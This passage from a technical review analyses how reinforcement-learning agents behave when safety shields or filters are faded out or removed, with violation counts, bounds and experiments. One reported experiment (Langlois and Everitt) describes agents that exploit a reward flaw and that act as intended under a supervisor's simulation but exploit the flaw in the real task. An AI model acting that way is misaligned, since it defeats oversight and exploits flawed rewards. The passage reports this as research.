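| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Fade-out | 27 | 5 |

These figures must be counts of violations, not violations "per episode" as the caption says, because the caption also states that an agent can have at most one violation per episode. The caption mentions 5,000 episodes, which is the right denominator for the first column and means that the unshielded agents broke the safety rule in 63 per cent of their training episodes. For the other methods, the first 1,000 episodes contained no violations, so 4,000 is a fairer denominator. On that basis, the violation rate was 47 per cent after a sudden switch-off and 0.7 per cent from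 the start of the fade-out onwards.

The second column is harder to interpret, because the paper does not define "after". The most natural reading is a separate test of 5,000 episodes once training had finished. The unshielded agents would then have broken the rule in 20 per cent of episodes, the agents with a sudden switch-off in 10 per cent, and the fade-out agents in 0.1 per cent. The unshielded agents' 1,023 violations are too many to have come from the last 1,000 training episodes or from the regular evaluations, which ran ten episodes every 100, or about 500 in total. Even if the separate test was as short as the figures allow, the rate for the fade-out agents was at most 0.5 per cent.

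The figures are averages over six tasks, so they do not show how the results varied between tasks. An average of 27 violations means about 162 in total, which may have been spread evenly or may all have occurred in one task. Likewise, a rate of 47 per cent could mean that the sudden switch-off was disastrous in three tasks and harmless in the other three. In their appendix, Carr and colleagues show reward curves for each task, for DQN as well as REINFORCE, but do not break down the violations by task. They also do not say how many times they repeated each training run, so the table does not show how much the numbers would vary with a different random seed. The gap between 1,867 and 27 is so wide that chance is unlikely to account for all of it, but the exact ratio means little.

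The abstract's claim that the agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting" is stronger than the table supports, since only agents that kept their shield had no violations. The results section contains the more careful conclusion that gradual deactivation cannot prevent violations completely.

Even the sudden switch-off halved the number of violations after training compared with never using a shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the opposite result for agents playing a game with competing snakes. One agent earned rewards for cutting off its opponent, which requires getting dangerously close. After 270,000 training episodes, the researchers ran the agents without a shield, and the one trained without a shield did better than every agent trained with one. Carr and colleagues' agents trained for a further 4,000 episodes after the shield came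 off, whereas these agents had no such training. Those extra episodes may account for much of the reduction in violations, which would make the two results compatible. The difficulty of the tasks may also matter, because Carr and colleagues' unshielded agents often failed to find the goal at all and so were a weak standard of comparison.

### The reward curves

To average rewards over tasks with different scales, Carr and colleagues convert each task's total reward to a number between 0 and 1. In Refuel and Evade they divide it by 10. In Rocks they add 10 and divide by 30, and in the other three tasks they add 1,000 and divide by 2,000. They then plot this normalised reward over the 5,000 episodes for the four training methods.

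After the sudden switch-off, the agents still did better than agents that had never had a shield. Carr and colleagues attribute this to the agents' earlier successes with the shield. With the gradual fade-out, performance "mirrors the shielded condition", and the curve shows no loss of skill as the shield is removed.

The curves are less informative about safety. Each point uses ten evaluation episodes per task, and an agent that has an accident once in 100 episodes would get through about 90% of such evaluations without one. The plots are also smoothed over five evaluations, or 500 training episodes, so a sharp drop just after the switch that lasted only 100 episodes would appear at about a fifth of its true depth. The conversion to a common scale also makes some failures look less severe. In Avoid, an agent that hides in the corner for the whole episode gets −100, which becomes 0.45 on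 the common scale, while one that a patrol catches early gets close to 0. Pranger and Könighofer conclude from their lava task that good task performance does not imply safety. For the fade-out, the violation counts are therefore stronger evidence than the curves, although they are poorly labelled.

### The expected number of violations

A simple formula shows what a fade-out can and cannot save. Number the episodes from the start of the fade, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the shield is on in episode $k$. Let $v_k$ be the probability that the agent, as trained so far, would commit a violation in that episode if it had no shield. If the shield is perfect and the random draw happens once per episode, a violation requires the shield to be absent and the agent to err, which has probability $(1-p_k)\,v_k$. Expected values add up even when the episodes depend on each other, so the expected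 number of violations is

$$\mathbb{E}[V]=\sum_{k}(1-p_k)\,\mathbb{E}[v_k].$$

In an example with invented numbers, $v_k$ is 40 per cent when the fade begins, and 4,000 episodes of training follow. The shield is either switched off suddenly or faded out, with $p$ falling in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 100 episodes (fast) or 1,000 episodes (slow). How the three options compare depends on how the agent improves.

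| How the agent improves | Sudden switch-off | Fast fade | Slow fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk halves every 100 episodes, shielded or not | 58 | 42 | 8 |
| Risk halves every 100 unshielded episodes | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Risk stays at 40 per cent | 1,600 | 1,580 | 1,400 |

If the agent becomes safer with every episode, a slow fade prevents many violations, because the shield covers the period when the agent is most dangerous. In this case, doubling the length of a long fade halves the number of violations. But if the agent learns about safety only from unshielded episodes, a slow fade spreads the same 58 violations over a longer period. An agent that does not improve has slightly fewer violations with a slow fade, only because it spends fewer of the 4,000 episodes unshielded.

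Delay alone cannot explain Carr and colleagues' result. If $v_k$ had been the same under both methods in every episode, the shield would have had to prevent almost 99 per cent of violations to reduce them from 1,867 to 27, and so stay on for nearly all of training. The fade-out agents would then have finished training as unsafe as the others and committed about 500 violations in the final test, but they committed 5. Unless the shield was still partly on in that test, they had learned a much safer policy from far fewer accidents.

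One possible reason is how REINFORCE assigns credit. When an episode ends in a crash, the update tends to make every action in it less likely, including the good ones that led most of the way to the goal. After a sudden switch-off, crashes may be so frequent that the agent unlearns the route it learned with the shield on. During a fade-out, an occasional crash among many successes does less damage and is easier to distinguish from them. The high learning rate would worsen the damage after a sudden switch-off. If this explanation is right, part of the advantage of fading is specific to this algorithm and its settings, and a smaller learning rate might make a sudden switch-off much less harmful. Violation counts for the other four algorithms would help test this explanation.

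Alternatively, the experiment may have used the direct penalty for forbidden actions that the earlier version describes. The snake experiment gives some reason to doubt that such a penalty would be enough. Some of its agents received −100 for every action the shield blocked, but they learned the safety rule less well than the agent trained without a shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the penalty came too early, for moves that could lead to an accident later rather than moves that caused one immediately.

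The formula treats $v_k$ as given, but the schedule affects how quickly the agent becomes safer, and that effect seems to have mattered most in this experiment. The formula also omits violations that an imperfect shield lets through, which would add a term for the episodes with the shield on. It counts a scratched bumper and a fatal collision as one violation each, and it excludes violations after training. At 0.1 per cent per episode, a delivery service that made 1,000 trips a day would still have about one violation a day.

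### What the agents gained by losing the shield

Removing an over-protective shield should let the agent earn more reward. In Carr and colleagues' curves, the fade-out agents match the shielded ones but do not overtake them. The experiment is good evidence that agents can keep what they learned, but it does not show that removal brought any benefit. These tasks may offer little room for improvement. In Refuel, for instance, the unshielded rover had an advantage only in very short episodes. A better test of the original idea would use a shield that clearly blocks the best route and check whether the agents find that route as the shield fades out.

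The agents in the reward plot also received the state estimator's list of possible states throughout, and those in the violation table presumably did too. Carr and colleagues explain that a network trained with this list cannot run without it, because part of its input would be missing, and they leave that problem to later work. The estimator updates the list after every move, using the same model of possible transitions as the shield, while the shield only looks up which actions the list allows. Fading out the shield therefore probably saves little computation, and formal verification of the agent must still include the estimator.

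### Rules that tolerate an occasional breach

A warehouse robot may be barred from the packing area only because it gets in people's way there. Entering the area is then, in Carr and colleagues' words, "unfortunate but not safety-critical". The staff can tolerate a few dozen intrusions while the robot learns, and it may be good enough if the trained robot enters once in a thousand trips.

For a rule that the agent must never break, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one violation. If violations occur roughly independently, the chance of getting through the fade without any is about $e^{-\mathbb{E}[V]}$. The slow fade above, with 8 expected violations, has a 0.03 per cent chance of avoiding them all. To bring the chance of a violation below 1 per cent, the expected number would have to be about 0.01, which would take a fade of more than 800,000 episodes even under the most favourable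 assumption in the example. If only unshielded episodes teach the agent, no schedule that ends with the shield off for good can meet this target, because the agent has to go through the same accidents whatever their timing.

A designer can avoid this by fading the shield out in a simulator. The remaining problems are then the agent's residual violation rate and any difference between the simulator and the real world. The designer can also fade out only some of the rules. For example, a drone's shield might forbid flying near people and flying over a neighbour's garden. The designer could fade out the rule about gardens and keep the rule about people permanently, so that the agent never has to learn about people from its own mistakes.

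## Mathematical results on policies that lose their shield

Carr and colleagues' violation counts show that switching a shield off suddenly can be dangerous, but not why an agent that has never broken a rule behind its shield breaks it so often without one. Part of the reason is how learning algorithms update a policy, as an example with three actions shows. Related mathematical results give conditions under which removing the shield is safe.

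### Three actions, one of them blocked

Consider an agent that faces a single situation with three possible actions. One is the best, one is worse but harmless, and one is dangerous. A pre-shield blocks the dangerous one. The policy is a table with one score $z_a$ for each action, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

All the scores start at 0, so without a shield the agent would pick each action a third of the time. The shield removes the dangerous action from the sum, and the agent picks each of the other two half the time.

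Whenever the best action earns a reward, the update raises its score and lowers the harmless action's score by the same amount. The dangerous action's score stays at 0 because it has no influence on the probabilities the agent chose from. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a similar example with four equally likely actions, where the first earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update changes the four scores by +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the third action masked, the changes are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33.

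Suppose that training has moved the two permitted scores to +1.5 and −1.5.

| Action | Score | Probability with the shield | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +1.5 | 95.3% | 78.6% |
| Harmless | −1.5 | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Dangerous | 0 | 0% | 17.5% |

The agent has learned its task well and has never broken the rule, but without the shield it would choose the dangerous action on more than one in six visits. If an episode contained ten such situations, it would choose the dangerous action at least once in 85 per cent of episodes.

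Further training behind the shield lowers the dangerous action's 17.5 per cent probability only by raising the best action's score, and the updates shrink as the agent becomes surer of its choice. With average updates and a constant learning rate, halving that probability takes about four times as much training in total, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent would take nearly 40,000 times as much. If the agent could try the dangerous action and be penalised for it, each halving would eventually take only about twice as much.

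The 17.5 per cent also depends on an arbitrary starting point, because training behind the shield added no information about the danger. If the dangerous action's score had started at +1, the final probability would be 37 per cent, and at −1 it would be 7 per cent.

One possible remedy is what Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, in which the agent chooses from the masked probabilities but the update is computed from the unmasked ones. The blocked action's score then falls whenever a permitted action earns a positive reward and rises whenever one earns a negative reward, so it still does not measure danger. Naive masking also made the policy change much more abruptly from one update to the next. On the largest map of the strategy game they used, agents needed 49 per cent of the training time to master the task with naive masking, compared with 18 per cent with ordinary masking. Agents trained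 with ordinary masking kept some of their skill when the mask was removed, so the table overstates the problem in some cases.

Unlike a table, a neural network trained in one situation also changes its scores in others, as in the staircase example. This can make an action more likely even though the shield blocks it. For example, steering left can be useful on open ground, while the shield blocks it beside a wall. Training raises the score for steering left on open ground, and if the network represents the two places similarly, the score beside the wall rises too.

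Zabounidis and colleagues measured this similarity as the correlation between a network's internal activity in states where an action is valid and in states where it is not. With masking, the correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1 throughout training. The correlation fell to about 0.4 when they also trained the network to predict which actions were valid. The agent can use those predictions in place of the original mask, though they amount to a learned shield.

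### Learning from the executed action

Q-learning, the basis of the DQN algorithm, estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove that even when something else can override the agent, Q-learning with a table of values converges to the policy that would be best if nothing ever did, provided that it records the executed action. A designer who plans to remove the shield would want this policy, as long as the reward penalizes accidents heavily enough.

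The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which a strict shield prevents. The agent never observes the result of a blocked action, so its estimate for that action stays at its starting value, like the score of 0 in the softmax example. If the algorithm records the proposed action instead of the executed one, the shield becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning optimizes the policy for that shielded environment.

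If a shield applies with a probability below 1 and the agent keeps exploring, the agent still executes every action occasionally. Q-learning could therefore learn the right values while the shield still applies some of the time. This supports fading out the shield, but the theorem describes only the limit of infinite training and does not bound the number of accidents during training.

An agent that ignores overrides may also be unsafe once they stop. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the agent could earn a reward of 2 by completing a real task or 3 by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. Before the real task, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the real task, which gave the agent a reward of −3. In all 100 runs, Q-learning produced an agent that kept trying to exploit the flaw and would have succeeded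 if the supervisor had not consistently stopped it.

Langlois and Everitt also trained agents with an evolutionary method, which varies the whole policy and keeps the variants that earn the most reward. These agents completed the simulated task as intended but exploited the flaw in the real one. So an algorithm that ignores the override keeps proposing the forbidden action, while one that accounts for it may find a way around it. In both cases, the underlying problem is that the task reward favours the forbidden behaviour.

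### Action aliasing

An agent behind a post-shield can propose a dangerous action, but it then experiences the result of the corrected action. For example, if the filter of the car moving towards a wall currently allows no acceleration above −0.4, it changes proposals of −0.3, 0 and 1 all to −0.4, and all three lead to the same next state and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this action aliasing. The agent cannot tell from the reward that full throttle (1) was worse than gentle braking (−0.3).

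They analyse filters that replace an unsafe command $u$ in state $x$ with the nearest safe one:

$$\Phi(x,u)=\arg\min_{\tilde u}\ \tfrac12\lVert \tilde u-u\rVert^2\quad\text{such that } \tilde u \text{ is safe in } x.$$

With two controls, such as the thrusts of a drone's two rotors, the safe commands form a region in a plane. Markgraf and colleagues assume that this region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. The filter moves an unsafe proposal to the nearest point on the region's edge, so all proposals on a line that leaves the edge at a right angle end up at the same point. At a corner, the filter moves a whole wedge of proposals to a single point.

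Aliasing affects actor-critic algorithms, which include most algorithms for continuous control. In these algorithms, a critic network estimates the total reward that will follow an action, and an actor network serves as the policy. If the actor chooses actions without randomness, training shifts its action in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. A perfect critic assigns the same value to all aliased actions, so its estimate is flat in the direction that leads back to the safe region. Training can still improve the action parallel to the region's edge, but it doesn't push the action towards the edge.

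Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated drone held in one state. They trained a critic on random actions and then updated the proposed action 50 times. Without a filter, the proposal reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter, it stopped at an unsafe action, and even the filter's correction of that action was not the best one.

### A filter in the environment or in the policy

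In that example, the filter was part of the environment, so the learning algorithm did not know it existed. A designer can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy network and compute how each correction depends on the proposal. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi^{\perp}$ for the policy with its filter, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi^{\perp}(x)=\nabla_u\Phi(x,u)\;\nabla_\theta\,\pi(x).$$

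This can remove the learning signal, even though it gives the algorithm exact information about the filter. For the car, $\Phi$ is the smaller of $u$ and −0.4, so its slope is zero for every proposal above −0.4. The update multiplies the critic's gradient by this slope, so the result is zero whatever the critic has learned. With more controls, the product loses the component perpendicular to the edge of the safe region. A filter in the environment causes less trouble in practice because a real critic is imperfect, and its estimated gradient may still point towards the safe region.

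Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. For some algorithms with random policies, including A2C, the two designs produce identical updates. With TD3, whose policy is not random, the two designs did about equally well at balancing a pendulum, but the filter in the environment gave clearly better results in three harder tasks, where several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. Training also took roughly 4 to 12 times as long with the filter in the policy.

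The proof of equal rewards constructs a policy for the filtered environment by choosing, for each desired safe action, any proposal that the filter would correct to that action. All these policies earn the same reward with the filter, but most would be unsafe without it. Even an algorithm that finds an optimal policy for the filtered environment may therefore find one that is unsafe once the filter is removed.

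### Penalties that grow with the correction

An intervention penalty can break the tie. If every correction costs the same amount, though, the penalty itself suffers from aliasing, because full throttle and a command just over the limit cost the same. The usual remedy is to subtract

$$w\,\lVert u-\Phi(x,u)\rVert^2$$

from the reward, where $w$ sets the size of the penalty. A proposal far outside the safe region then costs more than one near the edge, and the critic's estimate slopes back towards safety.

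Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering past obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. For TD3 with the filter in the environment, the table gives the average number of interventions per test episode, followed by the average total reward.

| Task | No penalty | $w=0.5$ | $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 (−11.5) | 0 (−29.3) | 0 (−45.5) |
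| Drone | 194 (−49.4) | 64 (−43.8) | 46 (−42.8) |
| Obstacles | 84 (−34.2) | 80 (−32.7) | 97 (−48.1) |
| Building | 17 (−16.1) | 0.4 (−20.0) | 0 (−20.9) |

Without a penalty, the drone's policy needed correcting at almost every step, assuming episodes last 200 steps, as they seem to. The largest penalty cut corrections by three quarters and improved the reward, but the remaining 46 are still far too many for a drone that is about to lose its filter. In the building task, the penalty removed the need for corrections but lowered the reward somewhat. In the obstacle task, the largest penalty led to more corrections and a lower reward. Markgraf and colleagues point out that safety and performance are hard to balance there because the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. The formula may contribute, since squaring makes the penalty for small corrections tiny, and an agent could accept such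 a correction at every step.

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the missing gradient. Some researchers instead add the distance between the proposal and its correction to the training loss. This pulls an unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe region and no further. A policy that aims exactly at a straight edge and adds symmetrical random noise would still make an unsafe proposal half the time. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a second critic to predict future penalties, which can lead the policy into the interior of the region. They kept the filter on in every test, so their intervention counts measure how often the agents proposed unsafe actions, but not how many accidents would have followed without the filter.

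### An intervention rule based on relative risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a training method whose policies are meant to run without a shield. It also proves limits on how often such a policy fails and how much reward it gives up.

The method assumes that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and that an accident ends all further reward. It discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The experiments use $\gamma=0.99$, so the total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. The failure probability is discounted in the same way, so it equals the chance of an accident before a random stopping time, with a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step.

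SAILR needs a backup policy $\mu$ that is safe from the usual starting states, and an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the failure probability if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the backup policy then takes over. The shield intervenes when the proposed action is riskier than the backup policy's own choice by more than a threshold $\eta$:

$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta.$$

The left side is called an advantage, a standard term for how much one action differs in value from a policy's usual behaviour. If $\eta$ is 1 per cent, the shield intervenes when the backup policy has a 2 per cent chance of failure and the proposed action has a 5 per cent chance. In a state where the backup policy would fail half the time, the shield permits any action with a risk of up to 51 per cent. A fixed limit of 10 per cent would block everything in that state, even though the agent's action might be safer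 than the backup policy's.

The comparison with the backup policy also guarantees that every state has at least one permitted action, because the action with the lowest estimated risk always passes. Wagener and colleagues call such a set of blocked actions "partial", and their proof that the agent can learn to avoid interventions depends on this property.

### A training problem in which a rescue earns nothing

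When the shield intervenes, the backup policy takes the real system to safety, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the blocked action led to a penalty $\tilde R$ and ended the episode. Wagener and colleagues call the problem described by this record the surrogate problem, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it.

This removes the incentive to rely on the shield. A car that proposes full throttle near a wall now receives a penalty and loses all future rewards. In the softmax example, the agent could propose the dangerous action, and each proposal would lower that action's score without causing an accident.

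Wagener and colleagues prove that if the penalty is negative and the blocked set is partial, the best policies in the surrogate problem never trigger the shield. Whenever a policy would propose a blocked action, one can change it to propose a permitted action in the same state. This avoids the penalty and cannot reduce the other rewards, which are never negative.

The argument fails if the agent can reach a state where the shield blocks every action. In Wagener and colleagues' counterexample, the agent can earn a reward of 1 by moving into such a state, or earn nothing by going elsewhere. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, moving into that state is worth $1-0.99=0.01$, so the best policy always does it. The shield prevents an accident every time during training, but once it is removed, the agent always has one. A penalty above 1.01 would be enough here, but if the penalty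 came only after 500 steps, discounting would raise the required amount to about 150, so no single penalty works for every problem.

### The cost of over-protection

The main theorem, for a penalty of −1, concerns a trained policy $\hat\pi$ that runs without its shield. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which its total reward in the surrogate problem falls short of the best possible. Let $P(\pi^*)$ be the probability that the shield would interrupt some other policy $\pi^*$, with the same weighting over time as the failure probability. If $V$ stands for the total reward from the starting states, then

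$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon.$$

The policy $\pi^*$ can be any policy, including the best one. The first term on the right limits how much reward the agent can lose because the shield is over-protective. With a discount factor of 0.99, this term is 200 times the chance that the shield would interrupt the best policy. If that chance is 1 per cent, the agent loses at most 2 of a possible 100 points of reward, and if it is 10 per cent, at most 20. The second term accounts for imperfect training.

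The factor of 200 is rounded up from the 101 in the proof. If interrupted, the best policy loses at most the 100 points it might still have earned plus the penalty of 1. With a factor of 101, a 10 per cent chance of interruption lowers the policy's average score by at most about 10 points.

Both figures are upper limits, and the actual loss may be much lower. Suppose the best route for a delivery drone always passes between two buildings and the shield blocks it after 30 steps. With discounting, the weighted chance of interruption is about 74 per cent, and the sharper limit on the loss is about 75 points. If another route is only slightly longer, the actual loss is tiny, but the formula does not account for alternative routes.

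The agent loses no reward if the shield never interrupts the best policy. Wagener and colleagues show that this happens when the best policy is perfectly safe and the shield uses exact risks, the safest possible backup policy and a threshold of zero. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* similarly proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce reward in the long run. For other shields, removal after training does not recover the lost reward, because the agent has learned to avoid everything the shield blocked. The agent would have to keep learning after the removal to recover it.

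### The limit on failures without the shield

The theorem's other half limits the failure probability $F$ of the unshielded policy:

$$F^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\bar Q_0(\mu)+\frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\,2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon.$$

The first term, $\bar Q_0(\mu)$, is the estimated failure probability of the backup policy from the starting states. An agent that has learned to stay in states the backup policy can handle takes on that policy's risk of failure.

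The middle term comes from the shield's tolerance. The threshold $\eta$ is the extra risk that the shield allows at each step, and $\sigma$ measures how much the risk may be underestimated at each step. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies both by 100, because small risks accumulate over an episode. A threshold of 0.0001 therefore adds at most 1 percentage point to the failure probability. The $2\gamma$ caps the term at 198, which has no practical effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

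Wagener and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.08 and 0.2 in their experiments. For the last two, the middle term of the formula alone is 8 and 20, far above the maximum probability of 1. A sharper inequality inside the proof gives 89 and 95 per cent, even for a flawless backup policy and perfect training, so the theorem gives almost no assurance for those experiments.

The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the learner's whole shortfall in reward, added directly to a probability. If an agent could earn 100 points and earns 99, $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the limit on its failure probability is at least 100 per cent. To keep this term below 1 percentage point, the agent would have to come within 0.01 points of the best possible total. The limit is loose because it has to cover the worst explanation for the missing reward. An agent may lose a point because it drives a little too slowly, without ever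 being in danger, or because it keeps triggering the shield when it has little future reward to lose.

A larger penalty tightens the limit. For a general penalty $\tilde R$, the last term becomes $\varepsilon/|\tilde R|$, and the factor in the reward formula becomes $|\tilde R|+1/(1-\gamma)$. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 would divide the last term by 100 and only about double the reward lost to over-protection, from 101 to 200 times the chance of interruption. But $\varepsilon$ may also grow, because very large penalties make the updates erratic and training less reliable.

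The theorem assumes that $\varepsilon$ is small. Standard algorithms with neural networks do not guarantee this, and a designer can rarely calculate $\varepsilon$ because the best possible reward is unknown. Filter distillation, in which the agent learns to imitate the shield's corrections, has separate bounds.

### A limit based on the intervention rate

One step in the proof is more useful in practice than the theorem itself. If $\pi'$ is the policy $\pi$ with its shield on, and $P(\pi)$ is the probability that the shield intervenes at least once, then

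$$F^{\pi}\;\le\;F^{\pi'}+P(\pi).$$

The shielded and unshielded agents behave identically until the shield first intervenes. If an accident happens without the shield before any point where the shield would have intervened, it would also have happened with the shield. Any other accident without the shield happens after such a point. This argument applies to any post-shield that leaves permitted actions unchanged, whatever the training method.

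A designer can estimate both terms on the right without removing the shield. If the shield intervenes in 0.5 per cent of a trained agent's episodes, removing it adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate. With a pre-shield, the designer has to count how often the unmasked policy would have chosen a blocked action. In the softmax example, this would give the 17.5 per cent figure.

The inequality works in only one direction, so a high intervention rate does not prove that the agent is unsafe. An over-protective shield also blocks harmless actions. Markgraf and colleagues' drone received 46 corrections an episode, but without the shield it might crash every time or hardly ever, and only a test with the shield off could show which.

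### SAILR's experiments with the shield off

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots, training the policies with PPO. The first was a point robot that earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5 units, but had to stay within 2.5 units of a central line. Its backup policy braked until the robot stopped. The second was a half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot that earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body between two heights. Wagener and colleagues repeated the training 10 times for the point robot and 8 times for the half-cheetah, and compared SAILR with three methods that treat safety as a constraint on the learning algorithm.

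The point robot experiments used three estimates of risk: a neural network, an exact model of the robot, and a model with half the true mass. All three versions had fewer accidents in training than the competing methods, and their policies, when run without the shield, were also safer and earned more reward.

In the half-cheetah experiments, agents trained with a shield that planned 16 steps ahead were consistently safe after it was removed. Another shield used a simple rule that predicted only the height at the next step and intervened if it would leave a slightly narrowed range. Agents trained with this shield had no accidents in training but were consistently unsafe after it was removed.

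Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably let the robot reach states where every action was blocked, as in the counterexample with the trap. Looking one step ahead stopped episodes in time, but the agent did not learn to avoid the states that led to such states. The small penalty may have contributed. They used −0.1 for the half-cheetah, so by the formula above, each point of missing reward allows ten times as much risk as with a penalty of −1. In their experiments, larger penalties produced policies that were safer without the shield but earned less reward, as the theory predicts.

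The quality of the risk estimate mattered too. In the main experiments, the estimated risk rose gradually as the robot approached its limits, which made the shield more cautious. When Wagener and colleagues counted only actual violations, only the point robot with the exact model was both safe in training and successful afterwards. When the model had the wrong mass, there were more accidents in training, and the final policies were less safe and collected less reward. What an agent learns under an inaccurate shield can therefore do harm even after the shield is removed.

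### From sudden removal to a fade-out

The theorem concerns a shield that is removed all at once after training, so it provides no schedule for a fade-out. The inequality based on the intervention rate does extend to one. If a random draw before each episode leaves the shield on with probability $p$, the failure probability is at most

$$F^{\pi'}+(1-p)\,P(\pi).$$

A designer could use this to choose $p$ from measurements instead of fixing the schedule in advance. Suppose the fade-out may add at most one accident per 1,000 episodes. While the shield intervenes in 10 per cent of the episodes in which it is on, the designer can leave it off in 1 per cent of episodes. Once the intervention rate falls to 1 per cent, the shield can be off in 10 per cent of episodes, and at 0.1 per cent it can be removed entirely. If the agent stops improving, the share of episodes without the shield stops rising.

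Such a schedule would suit SAILR's training method, because the agent is penalized for blocked proposals while the shield is on and so can become safer without having accidents. Carr and colleagues' agents, behind a pre-shield, could learn to be safer only from unshielded steps. However, the measured rate applies only to the policy that produced it, so an agent that keeps learning needs new measurements. Once the shield is completely gone, the designer can get these only by still computing what the shield would have blocked.

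## Tests of trained agents with the shield switched off

Removing a shield that rarely intervenes can do only limited harm, but the effect of removing one that intervenes often can't be predicted from the intervention rate alone. Testing a particular agent with the shield off shows the effect directly. Several groups ran such tests between 2020 and 2022, when training methods designed for shield removal were still rare. In some tests the agents did just as well without the shield, and in others most of them failed.

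### Three tasks and four filters

Hamilton and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, filter, algorithm and feedback, and tested every finished agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

In the simplest task, the agent has to keep a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright for 200 steps. The other two tasks are spacecraft docking in two dimensions and in three. The spacecraft starts at rest between 100 and 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres a second. On the way it must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer, from about 0.41 metres a second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

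The tasks differ in how much an agent gains by breaking the safety rule. In the pendulum task, the agent earns the most reward by keeping the pendulum upright, which is also the safest position. In the spacecraft task, an agent that breaks the speed limit reaches its target sooner. This makes the reward for arriving worth more, because with the discount that Hamilton and colleagues chose for PPO, a reward loses about 1.1 per cent of its value with each step of delay.

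Hamilton and colleagues built explicit and implicit versions of two types of filter. Simplex filters switch to a backup policy, while barrier filters change the command as little as possible. An explicit filter checks commands against a formula for the safe set, and an implicit one simulates the backup policy to see whether it could still keep the system safe. The pendulum had only an implicit simplex filter.

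Hamilton and colleagues trained agents with and without a filter. Of those trained with the filter, some received no feedback about its interventions, while others received a penalty for each one, 1 in the pendulum task and 0.001 in docking. For a third group, the algorithm recorded the filter's command in place of the agent's own.

### Success with the filter on and off

In the pendulum task, PPO agents succeeded in 100 per cent of tests with the filter on or off, whether or not their training included a penalty. By the end of training they no longer triggered the filter, and agents trained without a filter balanced the pendulum just as well. Agents trained with the SAC algorithm and no penalty still triggered the filter about once in 27 episodes. With the filter off, their episodes lasted an average of 199.807 steps, which is consistent with a single fall, after seven steps, in 1,000 tests.

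Docking was much harder for the agents. The table gives the PPO agents' success rates (%) and the average number of steps per episode on which they broke the speed limit with the filter off.

| Task and filter | No penalty: success on / off | Violations off | With penalty: success on / off | Violations off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, implicit simplex | 92 / 34 | 148 | 73 / 46 | 148 |
| 2D, explicit simplex | 85 / 83 | 155 | 88 / 89 | 1.2 |
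| 2D, implicit barrier | 96 / 19 | 115 | 95 / 77 | 156 |
| 2D, explicit barrier | 96 / 23 | 127 | 93 / 80 | 153 |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 50 / 44 | 152 | 89 / 92 | 1.2 |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 60 / 55 | 134 | 94 / 93 | 1.0 |
| 3D, explicit barrier | 68 / 54 | 133 | 89 / 89 | 6.0 |

The table omits the implicit barrier filter in 3D, which intervened at every step. With that filter on, agents docked in only about 3 per cent of tests, regardless of how they had trained.

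The success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent still depends on its filter, because success here means docking, and an agent can dock after speeding most of the way. Agents trained without a penalty behind the 2D explicit simplex filter docked almost as often with the filter off as with it on, but with it off they broke the speed limit on 155 of an average of 230 steps.

The number of interventions partly predicted how agents would perform without the filter. Penalised agents trained with the 2D explicit simplex filter triggered it about once per episode and did no worse with it off. Penalised agents trained with the other three 2D filters triggered them between 108 and 205 times per episode, and all three groups docked less often and broke the speed limit a great deal without the filter. In 3D, however, the explicit barrier filter intervened 65 times per episode but removing it led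 to only 6 violations, so most of its corrections were unnecessary.

Even the best groups broke the limit about once per episode. In 1,000 tests, the 3D explicit simplex filter never intervened against its penalised agents. They must therefore have flown the same way with the filter on as with it off, and it presumably allowed these small breaches.

### Why the penalty helped only in some settings

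The penalty is only 0.001 each time the agent triggers the filter. An agent that triggers it 108 times loses 0.11 in reward, while docking earns 1, so the penalty does little to discourage the agent from using the filter as a brake. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

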